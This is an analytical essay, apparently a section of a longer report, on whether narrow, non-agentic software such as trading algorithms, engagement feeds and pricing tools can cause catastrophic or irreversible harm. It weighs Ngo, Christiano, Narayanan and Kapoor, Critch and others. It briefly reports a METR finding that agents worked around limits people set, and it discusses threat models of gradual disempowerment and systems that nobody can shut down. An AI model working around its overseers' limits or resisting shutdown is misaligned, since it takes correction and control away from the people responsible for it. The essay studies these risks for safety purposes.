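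In June 2026, California drivers brought one of the first cases under AB 325, suing Walmart, Marathon Petroleum, BP, 7-Eleven and other companies, which together run more than 1,700 filling stations in the state. According to the complaint, the companies shared confidential data through Kalibrate's software, which adjusted their prices automatically. The drivers allege that this raised petrol prices by up to 22 cents a gallon and diesel prices by up to 33 cents.

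No court has ruled on these claims. The highest figure the drivers allege, 22 cents a gallon, is about 5.8 US cents a litre. The 3.2 euro cents in Germany is an estimated average, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The two cases also involve different mechanisms. The drivers describe a shared service, so a victory for them would not show that independent programs learn to collude.

### The size of the harm and who chose the design

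A driver who buys 40 litres a week would lose about €67 a year to a price rise of 3.2 cents a litre. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that a tenant would lose $300 a year, while the White House economists estimate $840. For a poor household, $840 is a serious loss, and the national totals run to billions of dollars. Such losses could grow only so much further, because customers have alternatives. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that 79% of tenants who leave an apartment building in their data move to a rental not covered by the data, such as one in a smaller building.

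In the housing case, people made the important choices. RealPage's staff decided which data to pool and wrote the guardrails, and landlords chose to follow most of the recommendations. The Justice Department alleged that both groups knew the software was designed to align rents. If so, the higher rents are poor evidence that software can do harm nobody intended.

The petrol case is a better example of unintended harm, although the evidence about the software is thinner. Station owners bought the programs to increase their profits, but nobody has shown that anyone set them to match a rival's price cuts. The programs could monitor every rival through a database that the government had set up to help drivers find cheaper petrol.

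## Whether people can correct a harmful narrow system

The owner of a petrol station can switch off its pricing program at any time, and the program will do nothing to prevent it. Waddell & Reed could have stopped its selling program in 2010, and Facebook's engineers could change the weights in their ranking formula whenever managers agreed. Systems that plan are harder to correct because they can work around the limits people set. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a group that tests AI systems, describes OpenAI agents that did so. Narrow software does not plan, so its harm might seem to last only until people decide to end it.

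### Ngo's case that narrow software would lose

The AI researcher Richard Ngo defended a view like this in a 2021 essay on risks from narrow AI without agency. Ngo was responding to the idea of a "slow-rolling catastrophe", in which companies and governments leave more and more decisions to software that pursues easily measured targets, until people can no longer influence where society is going. The idea came from Ngo's reading of *What Failure Looks Like*, a 2019 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

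Ngo draws two expectations from earlier technology. The first is that useful technologies usually do more good than harm. Search engines, for example, mostly optimize simple measures but have still given people much better access to information. The second is that people tend to stop uses of technology that are bad for humanity. Ngo admits that the second is less reliable, since many harmful uses continue, but thinks an unprecedented harm would bring unprecedented support for stopping it.

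The main argument, made by Ngo, is that pushing a simple measure to an extreme against inventive opponents takes reasoning about as powerful and general as a human's, so software that could do it would no longer be narrow. Suppose a police force uses software to reduce the number of reported crimes. The first reductions might come from better patrols, but to push the number much lower, the software would have to discourage victims from reporting. Researchers could expose this by surveying the public. The software would then have to foresee the surveys, suppress or discredit them, and deal with whatever its critics tried next.

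Trial and error would be a poor way to teach narrow software such skills, because the feedback comes too late. If a program tried extortion, an arrest might come months later. Ngo adds that a more general system would rely less on a crude target, because people could train it to follow vaguer instructions.

Ngo also doubts that millions of programs with simple goals would push society in one direction, and thinks they might mostly cancel each other out. This depends on how much their goals have in common. If *N* programs each push by one unit, in directions with an average correlation of *ρ*, the typical size of the combined push is

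√(*N*(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)).

If a million independent programs each pushed one unit in a random direction, their combined push would typically be about 1,000 units. A correlation of only 0.01 between them would raise that to about 100,000. Feeds that anger the left and feeds that anger the right may partly offset each other's effect on elections. But every seller's pricing program can earn more if prices rise, and every platform gains if people spend more time on screens, so the effects on prices and screen time cancel out less.

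Ngo makes a partial exception for manipulation. Narrow software could become good at it because people provide plenty of feedback, human psychology changes slowly, and influencing one person depends little on the rest of the world. Ngo points out that many people avoid heroin because they know how addictive it is, and expects similar knowledge about addictive software to spread, along with tools such as website blockers. Ngo concludes that software addiction could become a large public health problem but not a catastrophe.

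### Christiano's replies

Christiano replied in the comments that *What Failure Looks Like* was never meant to be about narrow systems or systems without agency. The systems in both halves of that essay understand the world in detail and adapt their behaviour to reach their goals. Ngo then stopped fully endorsing this part of his argument and removed it from another version of his own essay.

The correction concerns what Christiano had meant, so it does not refute Ngo's reasoning about narrow software. Christiano also agreed, informally, that "non-agentic" reasoning is not a concern if "agentic" covers everything that steers the future. *What Failure Looks Like* therefore does not support the claim that a catastrophe may need neither agency nor generality.

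Ngo and Christiano also disagreed about feeds. Ngo thought that Facebook's feed steers the future, in a weak sense, toward political polarization. Christiano replied that it does so only in roughly the way a toaster steers the world toward more toast. In his view, a feed would steer toward polarization if it chose posts for their long-term effect on politics. If it just chooses posts that people will click on, and those posts happen to divide people, making it better at predicting clicks need not divide people more. This counts against the assumption that more capable systems do more harm.

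In A/B testing, a company tries versions of a feed on random groups of users and keeps whichever does best. Christiano thought this comes much closer to steering, especially if the tests covered more people and ran for longer. Such tests can favour versions that change their users, but they cannot select for effects that appear after the tests end. Christiano accepted that systems like this could steer the very long-term future only if they could somehow generalize from shorter periods. The company also chooses what to measure and can stop testing.

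Christiano also argued against the idea that simple goals cancel out. He said that easily measured goals are easier to pursue, so organizations that pursue them tend to succeed and gain control of more resources. Ngo objected that this is true only where success depends on people who look only at the measure. For example, he said, a company that chases revenue growth alone is more likely to go bankrupt than one that aims for sustainable growth. Christiano replied that long-term profit and survival are also easy to measure.

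Each of them can find support in the cases. Knight Capital's faulty program ruined the firm within an hour, which is the kind of discipline Ngo has in mind. A platform whose feed makes politics angrier suffers little of the resulting harm, so it may go on growing.

Ngo and Christiano also disagreed about the evidence people could use to catch a bad system. Ngo distinguished measurements quick enough to collect for training software, such as clicks, from slower ones that can show, after release, whether the software is doing a good job. Software that has learned only to raise clicks has not learned to fool a survey, so people could use a survey to decide whether to withdraw it. Christiano expected a smaller gap between the two kinds of measurement, because developers would look for ways to make their systems do well on the slower ones too.

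Facebook's user surveys in 2018 worked as Ngo hoped a slower measurement would. Many users said their feeds had got worse, but the company kept the new ranking score.

### How correction can fail without resistance

Ngo's argument depends on people opposing the software. Software that determined opponents could stop can still do harm for years if nobody with the power to change it wants to.

Profit is the most obvious reason people leave harmful systems in place. Facebook turned down or delayed fixes that would have reduced its own measure of success, and landlords had little reason to complain about software that recommended higher rents.

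Competition can stop a company from fixing a harmful feed even if the company would accept lower profits. Suppose two platforms each earn $10 billion a year. If both made their feeds less provocative, each would earn $9.5 billion. If only one did, it would earn $8 billion and its rival $11 billion. Each might give up half a billion dollars for a healthier feed but refuse to give up two billion, and a platform that acts alone loses two billion. A law that bound both would solve the problem. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes a real race of this type, in which TikTok pressured its competitors to fill their feeds with more recommendations.

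People may rely on a service too much to switch it off, but they can often change it while it runs, so dependence matters less in these cases than it might elsewhere. Facebook could cut the weight of an angry reaction to zero without closing its feed. Ngo considers a harder case, in which a single AI system runs an essential service such as an electricity grid and one bug could do enormous damage. Ngo expects ordinary precautions to deal with this, partly because people already distrust AI. That may be too optimistic where a central system is cheaper and has worked well for years, since trust tends to grow as accidents become rare.

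Harm from a feed can also take a long time to prove. Nobody can examine a depressed teenager the way investigators examine a car whose brakes failed, and find which part of the depression came from the feed. After the Los Angeles verdict, Meta said that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app", according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026). Meta has an interest in saying this, but the experiments on feeds do show how hard it is to separate one cause from the rest.

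The law may not cover the harm even when the evidence is good. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The lawyers in Los Angeles therefore built their case on design features such as endless scrolling and videos that play automatically. During the five-week trial, the companies repeatedly objected to questions that they thought came too close to content. A lawsuit about ranking would face this problem more directly, because ranking selects content. Competition law also has a gap, because two pricing programs can keep prices high without the agreement that most cases require.

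### How long correction took

| Case | Harm began | People noticed | First correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash | About 2:41 p.m. on 6 May 2010 | Within minutes | 2:45 p.m. the same day |
| Facebook's 2018 score | January 2018 | Summer 2018 | Spring 2020, for political and health posts |
| Rents set with RealPage's software | By 2017, if Calder-Wang and Kim are right | 2022 | November 2025 |

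CME Group's five-second trading pause cost the exchange almost nothing. The exchange had programmed it in advance, so nobody had to prove what was wrong or get permission to act. At Facebook, staff had to persuade managers who were responsible for usage, and the tenants had to persuade a court.

Facebook's record shows how much incentives matter, because the company responded to two problems with the same software at different speeds. Staff had planned changes within about five months when the new score reduced usage. The company took about a year to make a limited change to address harmful posts, and more than two years to announce wider tests. Incentives may not explain the whole difference, because Facebook could count lost users every day, while the harm from a false or divisive post is much harder to measure.

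Litigation took even longer. According to Strupp, tenants first sued in late 2022, and a filing dated 15 October 2026 showed that the court had approved the settlements. The settlements total $359.9 million, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, and are for tenants who rented flats covered by the software between October 2018 and November 2025. The companies that settled deny any wrongdoing.

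The settlement fund equals just under three months of the extra rent that tenants paid because of coordinated pricing, by Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate, or about five weeks of it by the White House economists' higher estimate. Settlements are usually smaller than the alleged loss because the people suing might have lost at trial. Landlords who had overcharged for seven years would still have kept most of the extra rent, so the new limits on RealPage's use of data matter more than the payment.

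The lawsuits over social media are at an earlier stage. The Los Angeles jury reached its verdict in March 2026, eight years after Facebook introduced its new score, and the trial judge refused in June to overturn it. The day before that verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million over harm to children. Meta said it would appeal in that case as well. According to ABC News, the Los Angeles verdict could influence thousands of similar lawsuits. Companies change their feeds constantly, but the courts have yet to settle which changes the law requires.

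### The people behind the objectives

People caused these delays, which suggests an objection to the idea of harm without general agency. Waddell & Reed's staff chose a program that ignored price, Facebook's managers set the weights and decided which to keep, and RealPage's employees designed the software that landlords used. The software may have lacked agency, but it belonged to organizations that could plan, understand the world and change their plans when something blocked them.

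Ngo's argument assumes that inventive people will oppose the software, but in the disputes over feeds and rents, some of the most capable people involved were defending it. Meta's lawyers can appeal against a verdict and question the evidence against a feed, which the feed cannot do itself. Ngo thinks governments can punish even the biggest companies if politicians and the public turn against them. This is probably true when everyone can see the harm, but it is less reassuring when the public cannot tell who is right.

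The objection weakens the claim that the harm "needed neither generality nor agency". The claim may be true of the programs, but if a harm continues because a company protects the program behind it for years, then the general intelligence of the people at that company is one of its causes. A catastrophe that developed this way would be a failure of human institutions as well as of software.

The flash crash is the clearest exception to the objection. People chose each program but not how the programs would interact, and no company tried to keep the crash going. The German petrol stations may be another exception, if their programs learned by themselves to respond to price cuts. The rent case is a much weaker one.

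Even when people choose the objective, software can reduce the number of people who have an occasion to object. Newspapers sold outrage long before Facebook existed, and landlords could already compare rents by phone. But a ranking formula applies one manager's decision to billions of posts, and pricing software can apply one set of rules to millions of flats, without staff having to approve each post or rent.

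Correction is also easier because people make the decisions behind these systems. Fines, lawsuits and new laws can change what a program's owners do, even though they can't deter the program itself. If the companies are the main source of the problem, governments already have tools for dealing with them.

### Whether ordinary institutions are enough

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can control AI much as they have controlled other technologies, through audits before release, monitoring afterwards, and fail-safes that return a faulty system to a safe state. They count the trading safeguards introduced after the flash crash as a success for this approach.

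They also argue that high-stakes fields adopt new software slowly, which leaves time to find mistakes. They reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts how people will behave or what will happen to them, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and found that most relied on statistical methods several decades old. A newer program from the hospital software company Epic, built to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, shows why caution makes sense. It did well in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs in those tests was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting sepsis from the doctor's own diagnosis.

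People can correct harmful practices even when companies are competing. Steamboat operators, meatpackers and early airlines cut corners on safety, but Narayanan and Kapoor say this stopped once regulation made companies bear the cost of their own accidents. In self-driving cars, the cautious company Waymo pulled ahead, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that social media has gone differently. Market pressure did not make companies serve the public well, and regulators were slow. They say this is because harm is much harder to trace to a feed than to a vehicle, and because society has had more than a century to develop standards for transport. In the early decades of the car, people did not think safety was the manufacturer's responsibility.

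This concession is the basis of the strongest reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Their examples of success mostly involve harms that people could see and trace, such as a plane crash. A narrow system is most likely to go uncorrected for a long time when the harm is gradual and its cause is disputed, and their main example of that kind, social media, is a failure. Success with steamboats and aircraft is therefore weak evidence that institutions will manage the next case like social media. Narayanan and Kapoor recognize that some future uses of AI will be like it, and they recommend gathering evidence early.

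The journalist Derek Thompson replies differently, arguing that AI's risks are emergent and unknown even to its developers, which could justify exceptional government powers, including bans on releasing some products. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss his argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). Thompson has more capable AI in mind, but interacting narrow programs can also surprise the people who wrote them, as they did in the 2010 flash crash.

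Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source. Nobody would need to predict the harm exactly, but governments would have to pass laws, provide money and coordinate many agencies. They admit that "we are not great at normal policymaking" and describe the US government's record on resilience as underwhelming. Their argument therefore gives more support to the view that institutions could contain these harms than to the view that they will.

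They also identify a situation in which learning from accidents would come too late. If one company's AI controlled almost every consumer device, a single failure could destroy data on a catastrophic scale, and the company later going out of business would do little to make up for the loss. They propose preventing such concentration. They leave military AI out of their analysis.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slower harms from companies pursuing their own interests to be extremely serious but probably not existential. Slow institutions may be good enough if the harm stays reversible until they act. Rents, for example, can fall after a settlement that took years to reach, even if tenants never recover most of what they paid. A late ruling would do far less good if the damage were already permanent.

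## Whether local harms can add up to an irreversible one

Rents raised by pricing software can fall again, and a platform can change its feed. Such harms would become a catastrophe only if something spread them across a civilization and made them permanent. Writers on AI risk have suggested that small harms could weaken a society until it collapses, that automated companies and governments could stop needing people, and that a simple program could set off weapons whose effects nobody can undo. These three suggestions assume AI systems with very different degrees of generality and agency.

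### How small harms might compound

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two paths to human extinction or permanent collapse. On the "decisive" path, a single abrupt event causes the catastrophe, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources. On the "accumulative" path, many smaller disruptions weaken a society's ability to recover, until it collapses under a shock it would once have survived. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which individually minor emissions add up. The distinction does not depend on how general the system is, since a narrow system with one extremely dangerous ability could also cause a decisive catastrophe.

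Kasirzadeh's main scenario is set in 2040, when AI assistants and agents run much of daily life. Fake videos and personalized propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack infrastructure. Governments watch their citizens, who begin to censor themselves. The richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Trading programs have made markets less stable.

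Civilization survives all of this until an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets collapse and riots break out. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order, and failing AI systems disrupt hospitals and communications. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars while governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate.

Some of the software in this story could be narrow, such as the trading programs and the facial recognition systems. But much of the manipulation comes from AI assistants and agents, and the last shock is a deliberate attack. Under the general hypothesis, the last shock could be anything, including a natural disaster, so a version with only narrow software is conceivable. Its defenders would have to show that such software can weaken a whole society enough for a shock to cause irreversible harm, and the measured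 effects of feeds and pricing programs are much too small to show that.

They would also have to show that the harms make each other worse. A tenant may pay too much rent and read an angry feed without either problem worsening the other. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) treats this interaction as a claim that needs its own argument. Bales argues that some harms reduce a society's capacity to deal with the rest. Inequality can cause unrest, and repeated emergencies can exhaust institutions, as COVID-19 did to British hospitals. Rich people who can buy protection may see little reason to act, and disinformation makes it harder for everyone else to agree on what to do.

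A toy model shows how much depends on this link. Suppose a society can repair 100 units of damage a year, and two harms cause 40 units each. It repairs all 80, so nothing accumulates. Now suppose one of the harms also cuts the capacity for repair to 70. Either harm alone would still leave no damage behind, but together they leave 10 units unrepaired in the first year. If *D* is the unrepaired damage, then

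*D* next year = *D* + 80 − (70 + *sD*),

where *s* is the effect of each unit of unrepaired damage on the capacity for repair. If *s* is zero, *D* reaches 100 after ten years. If *s* is −0.1, because damage makes repair harder, *D* reaches about 159 after ten years, and the society loses all capacity for repair in year 22. If *s* is +0.1, because visible damage persuades people to spend more on repair, *D* is about 65 after ten years and never passes 100.

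Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like Kasirzadeh's include only feedback that makes things worse, which amounts to assuming that *s* is negative. People in real societies notice that life is getting worse, argue about the cause and organize against it. The objection is slightly overstated, because Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and asks what might warn people that correction is about to fail. But the 2040 scenario does not explain why people put up with so much for so long.

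Resistance could also do damage. Jedlička expects major social conflict over AI, perhaps before the most advanced systems arrive. Bales accepts that harms can sometimes reduce each other, for example when a dramatic accident leads to careful regulation, but sets such cases aside to study how things could go badly wrong. The argument therefore shows that harms could compound, but not that they usually would.

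Correction may come late because early failures can do too little damage to prompt it. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh uses financial crises as a model of accumulating risk. Over decades of deregulation, banks kept less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so small failures did little damage and did not lead to stricter rules. The system withstood shocks until reserves fell below a tipping point. A quick recovery can therefore hide a growing weakness, and Vredenburgh suggests looking for it directly, as central banks do when they test how banks would cope with a sudden shock.

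Vredenburgh also points out that regulators may never see a decision large enough to justify caution. Suppose each of 1,000 decisions to adopt an AI system independently carries a 0.01% chance of catastrophe. A regulator might reasonably approve each one on its own, but the chance of at least one catastrophe across all 1,000 is about 9.5%.

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, to whom Vredenburgh was responding, reply that their account of AI risk already covers slow catastrophes. They imagine "relatively low-powered AIs" causing human extinction over hundreds of years. They do not say how this would happen or whether the AIs would be narrow, so the example describes a possibility but gives no evidence for it.

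*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that harm can build up through repeated use without any single event that clearly breaks a rule, and that people pay less attention to such harm because a sudden disaster is easier to imagine. The paper starts from social media, but its main concern is conversational AI, a more general technology that can discuss almost any subject.

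### Companies and governments that no longer need people

The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a different path in the essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same result no matter who carries out each step. Critch's example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it matters little who walks in front.

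Critch's main story, the "production web", begins with software that studies a company's finances and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon let it direct their staff, and it learns to settle disputes. Companies that automate less fall behind. The most automated companies increasingly trade with each other and build factories that can make almost anything. One develops software that can do engineering work, including improving the management software, and within a few years most of these companies have replaced all their workers.

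For a long time, people seem to benefit. The workers receive generous retirement packages, and goods are so cheap that nobody can convince a court that consumers have suffered. By the time people agree that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, everyone depends on the companies for basic needs and nobody can shut them down. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

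In another version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In a third, banks automate to keep up with the companies, and countries with strict rules relax them or lose influence. Each version ends the same way because competition to produce more keeps pushing people out. Fixing one company would achieve little because a less careful rival would overtake it. Critch therefore recommends reducing the competitive pressure as well as making individual AI systems safer.

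Critch uses "agent-agnostic" to mean only that the result does not depend on which agents do what, not that there are no agents. The software in the story plans, negotiates, manages people and designs machines, so it has both generality and agency. The story is a warning about competition between capable systems, and it does not support the claim that narrow ones would be enough.

Competition can also spread narrow software, as it has in trading and social media. But a program that only sets petrol prices cannot find a new supplier when the old one closes, or deal with a flood at the station. The company still needs people to handle such problems, and those people can switch the program off.

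Voting and shopping give people some control over society, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of people's protection comes from companies and governments needing their work. About 60% of US national income goes to workers, who spend much of it on things they want. A government that relies on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has more reason to educate them and listen to them than one that lives on oil revenue.

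If AI did most of this work, the protection would weaken. AI systems could also become better than people at harmful things that incentives already reward, such as making entertainment more addictive. Companies could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. If a government responded by taxing AI companies and giving the money to citizens, the citizens would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Eventually people might be unable to influence any of these institutions, or even to obtain food and shelter.

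This path requires less agency than Critch's story suggests, because no AI has to seek power and each one could do exactly what its owner asked. But it requires very general AI. Kulveit and colleagues contrast AI with earlier machines that automated narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, which freed people for more complicated work. They add that algorithms for trading, recommendation and logistics have taken over only a small share of economic decisions. By their account, trading programs and feeds resemble the earlier machines more than the AI they fear.

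Thousands of narrow programs, each doing one job, might still replace most workers without any general system among them. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise as automation spreads but collapse before machines can do everything, so the replacement might not have to be complete. However, somebody would have to handle rare problems and decide which program to use when circumstances changed. Automating that work would require something close to general ability. The evidence from trading, feeds and pricing does not help here, because none of that software has replaced the people who run the companies that use it.

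### Simple software connected to weapons

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at a warning centre near Moscow, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He told them it was a false alarm. A real attack would probably have involved far more than five missiles, the satellite system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket flames.

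The warning system looked for bright points that resembled rocket engines and raised an alarm when it found them. It had neither generality nor agency. Its errors were dangerous because they could have led to weapons being launched. Better software would have made it safer, so the case does not support the idea that more capable systems do more harm.

Petrov could not launch anything, and Soviet leaders might have waited for radar to confirm the attack, so the claim in some accounts that he single-handedly prevented a nuclear war goes too far. But the leaders would have had very little time, at one of the tensest moments of the Cold War. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner that strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board.

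People decided to shoot down the airliner, so human judgment is not always a safeguard. It helped on 26 September because Petrov could use knowledge that the software lacked, such as what an American attack would probably look like. It also helped in November 1979, when data from a training exercise entered the live US warning system and looked like a huge Soviet attack. US officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles.

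An invented example shows the value of such checks. Suppose a warning system gives one convincing false alarm every ten years, and officers wrongly believe one in a hundred of them. A mistaken launch would then happen about once every 1,000 years. If the same software could launch missiles by itself, a mistaken launch would happen about once every ten years.

Governments have mostly avoided that arrangement. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system for ordering retaliation if an attack had killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, officers in a bunker still had to approve the launch. In November 2024, US president Joe Biden and Chinese president Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

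Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, is concerned about less destructive weapons. In *Army of None* (2018), he warns of a "flash war", in which two countries' automated weapons react to each other so quickly that they start or widen a conflict before any leader decides to. Rival armies keep their software secret, so neither can test how the two sides' weapons would interact. No authority above them could pause the fighting the way an exchange can pause trading.

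In *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions*, Chiodo and Müller (2025) also give unintended military escalation as an example of harm caused by programs interacting. They note that many programs interact without their owners knowing, but that the countries involved in an escalation can at least identify each other. Governments could therefore agree on limits before a crisis.

Arbitrage programs linked futures to shares in the 2010 flash crash, but nothing similar automatically connects a clash between drones to a nuclear launch, which weakens the comparison. For a flash war to become a catastrophe, governments would have to automate every step between the clash and the launch, or leaders would have to mistake an accident for a deliberate attack and choose to escalate. The second seems more likely, and it would be partly a failure of human judgment.

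Electricity grids could fail in a similar way with less lasting results. Chiodo and Müller imagine several electricity companies that each program their customers' devices to switch on when demand is lowest. These programs could be as simple as timers. If they all pick 2 a.m., demand suddenly jumps. Two million electric cars charging at 7 kilowatts each would add 14 gigawatts, about the output of a dozen large nuclear reactors. The surge could cause a blackout, which could cut off the communication networks the companies need to switch the devices off again. But engineers usually restore power within days, so such a blackout would be a catastrophe only if it covered a very large area and damaged equipment that took months to replace.

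### The flash crash as a precedent for losing control

Chin connects the 2010 crash to the slower paths by treating it as a precedent for gradual loss of control. But in Chin's model of that risk, general AIs displace human workers and people then lose their autonomy, and the crash involved neither step. Chin's summary also classes gradual loss of control as a hazard of competence, whereas the selling program in 2010 was a hazard of incompetence, though Chin says in the detailed description that competence can vary.

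Chin is right that a technology can spread slowly and then fail within minutes, without any sudden advance in its capabilities. But slow adoption is different from accumulating damage. In 2010 the market weakened within a single day and recovered that afternoon. A precedent for losing control should be a case where people tried to regain it and failed.

The banking crisis that Vredenburgh describes fits Chin's definition better, because banks became more fragile for years before a shock exposed the weakness. But it is a poor precedent for harm from narrow software, because bankers and regulators allowed reserves to shrink. Governments also eventually contained the crisis, though at enormous cost.

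### What a few failures can show about much larger ones

The flash crash, engagement feeds and automated pricing became standard examples because they went wrong. Few people write about the software that runs lifts, filters spam or keeps warehouses stocked. If three comparable systems out of 30 caused serious harm, the failure rate would be 10%, but if it were three out of 30,000, the rate would be 0.01%. Nobody has a complete list of comparable systems, so it is impossible to tell from these three cases which figure is closer to the true rate.

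The same type of software may be harmless in one place and harmful in another. For example, someone who heard only about the German postcodes where both petrol stations had adopted pricing programs would overestimate how often such programs raise margins.

The best reply is that one failure is enough to prove that something is possible. After wind destroyed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in 1940, engineers took wind more seriously, even though other bridges were still standing. Similarly, the flash crash proved that programs with different owners and purposes can together cause a collapse that none of the owners wanted.

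This reply holds for harm of the kind and size that has already occurred. It does not prove that the same process could destroy a civilization, any more than the loss of one bridge proves that wind could destroy every bridge at once. Bales makes a similarly modest claim, comparing the study of AI catastrophes to NASA's study of how a space mission might fail. NASA investigates failures that are plausible enough to matter without first proving that they will happen. Plausibility is a good reason to investigate a danger and take cheap precautions, but it does not establish how likely the danger is.

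Small failures are also a poor guide to the frequency of very large ones. Suppose the chance that a failure is at least *x* times as costly as the smallest on record is

1/*x*^*α*,

where a higher *α* makes large failures rarer. If *α* is 1, one failure in ten is at least ten times as costly as the smallest, and one in 1,000 is at least 1,000 times as costly. If *α* is 2, the figures are one in 100 and one in a million. A record of ten failures would contain none of the tenfold kind about 35% of the time in the first case and 90% of the time in the second. Someone who saw no tenfold failure could not confidently tell which case was true, although the two estimates for a thousandfold failure differ by a factor of 1,000.

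Either formula might also stop holding well before losses reach the scale of a catastrophe. A share price cannot fall below zero, and a seller has no reason to raise a price past the most profitable point. Losses in markets and shops are therefore weak evidence about failures that would have to spread through other systems, such as power grids or weapons.

A long record without a catastrophe provides only limited reassurance. If about 14 small flash crashes happen on each US trading day, as Min and Borch report, there have been roughly 56,000 in the 16 years since 2010, and none became a catastrophe. A statistical rule of thumb is that if something has not happened in *n* independent trials, its probability in each trial could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. At 3 in 56,000 per crash and 3,500 crashes a year, the record alone could not rule out a catastrophe about every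 five years. The number of crashes does not affect this result, because it cancels out and leaves 16 years divided by three.

Nobody seriously expects a small flash crash every five years to end civilization, because we know how markets work. Even the worst fall in share prices leaves farms and factories standing, whereas a nuclear launch after a false alarm would destroy them.
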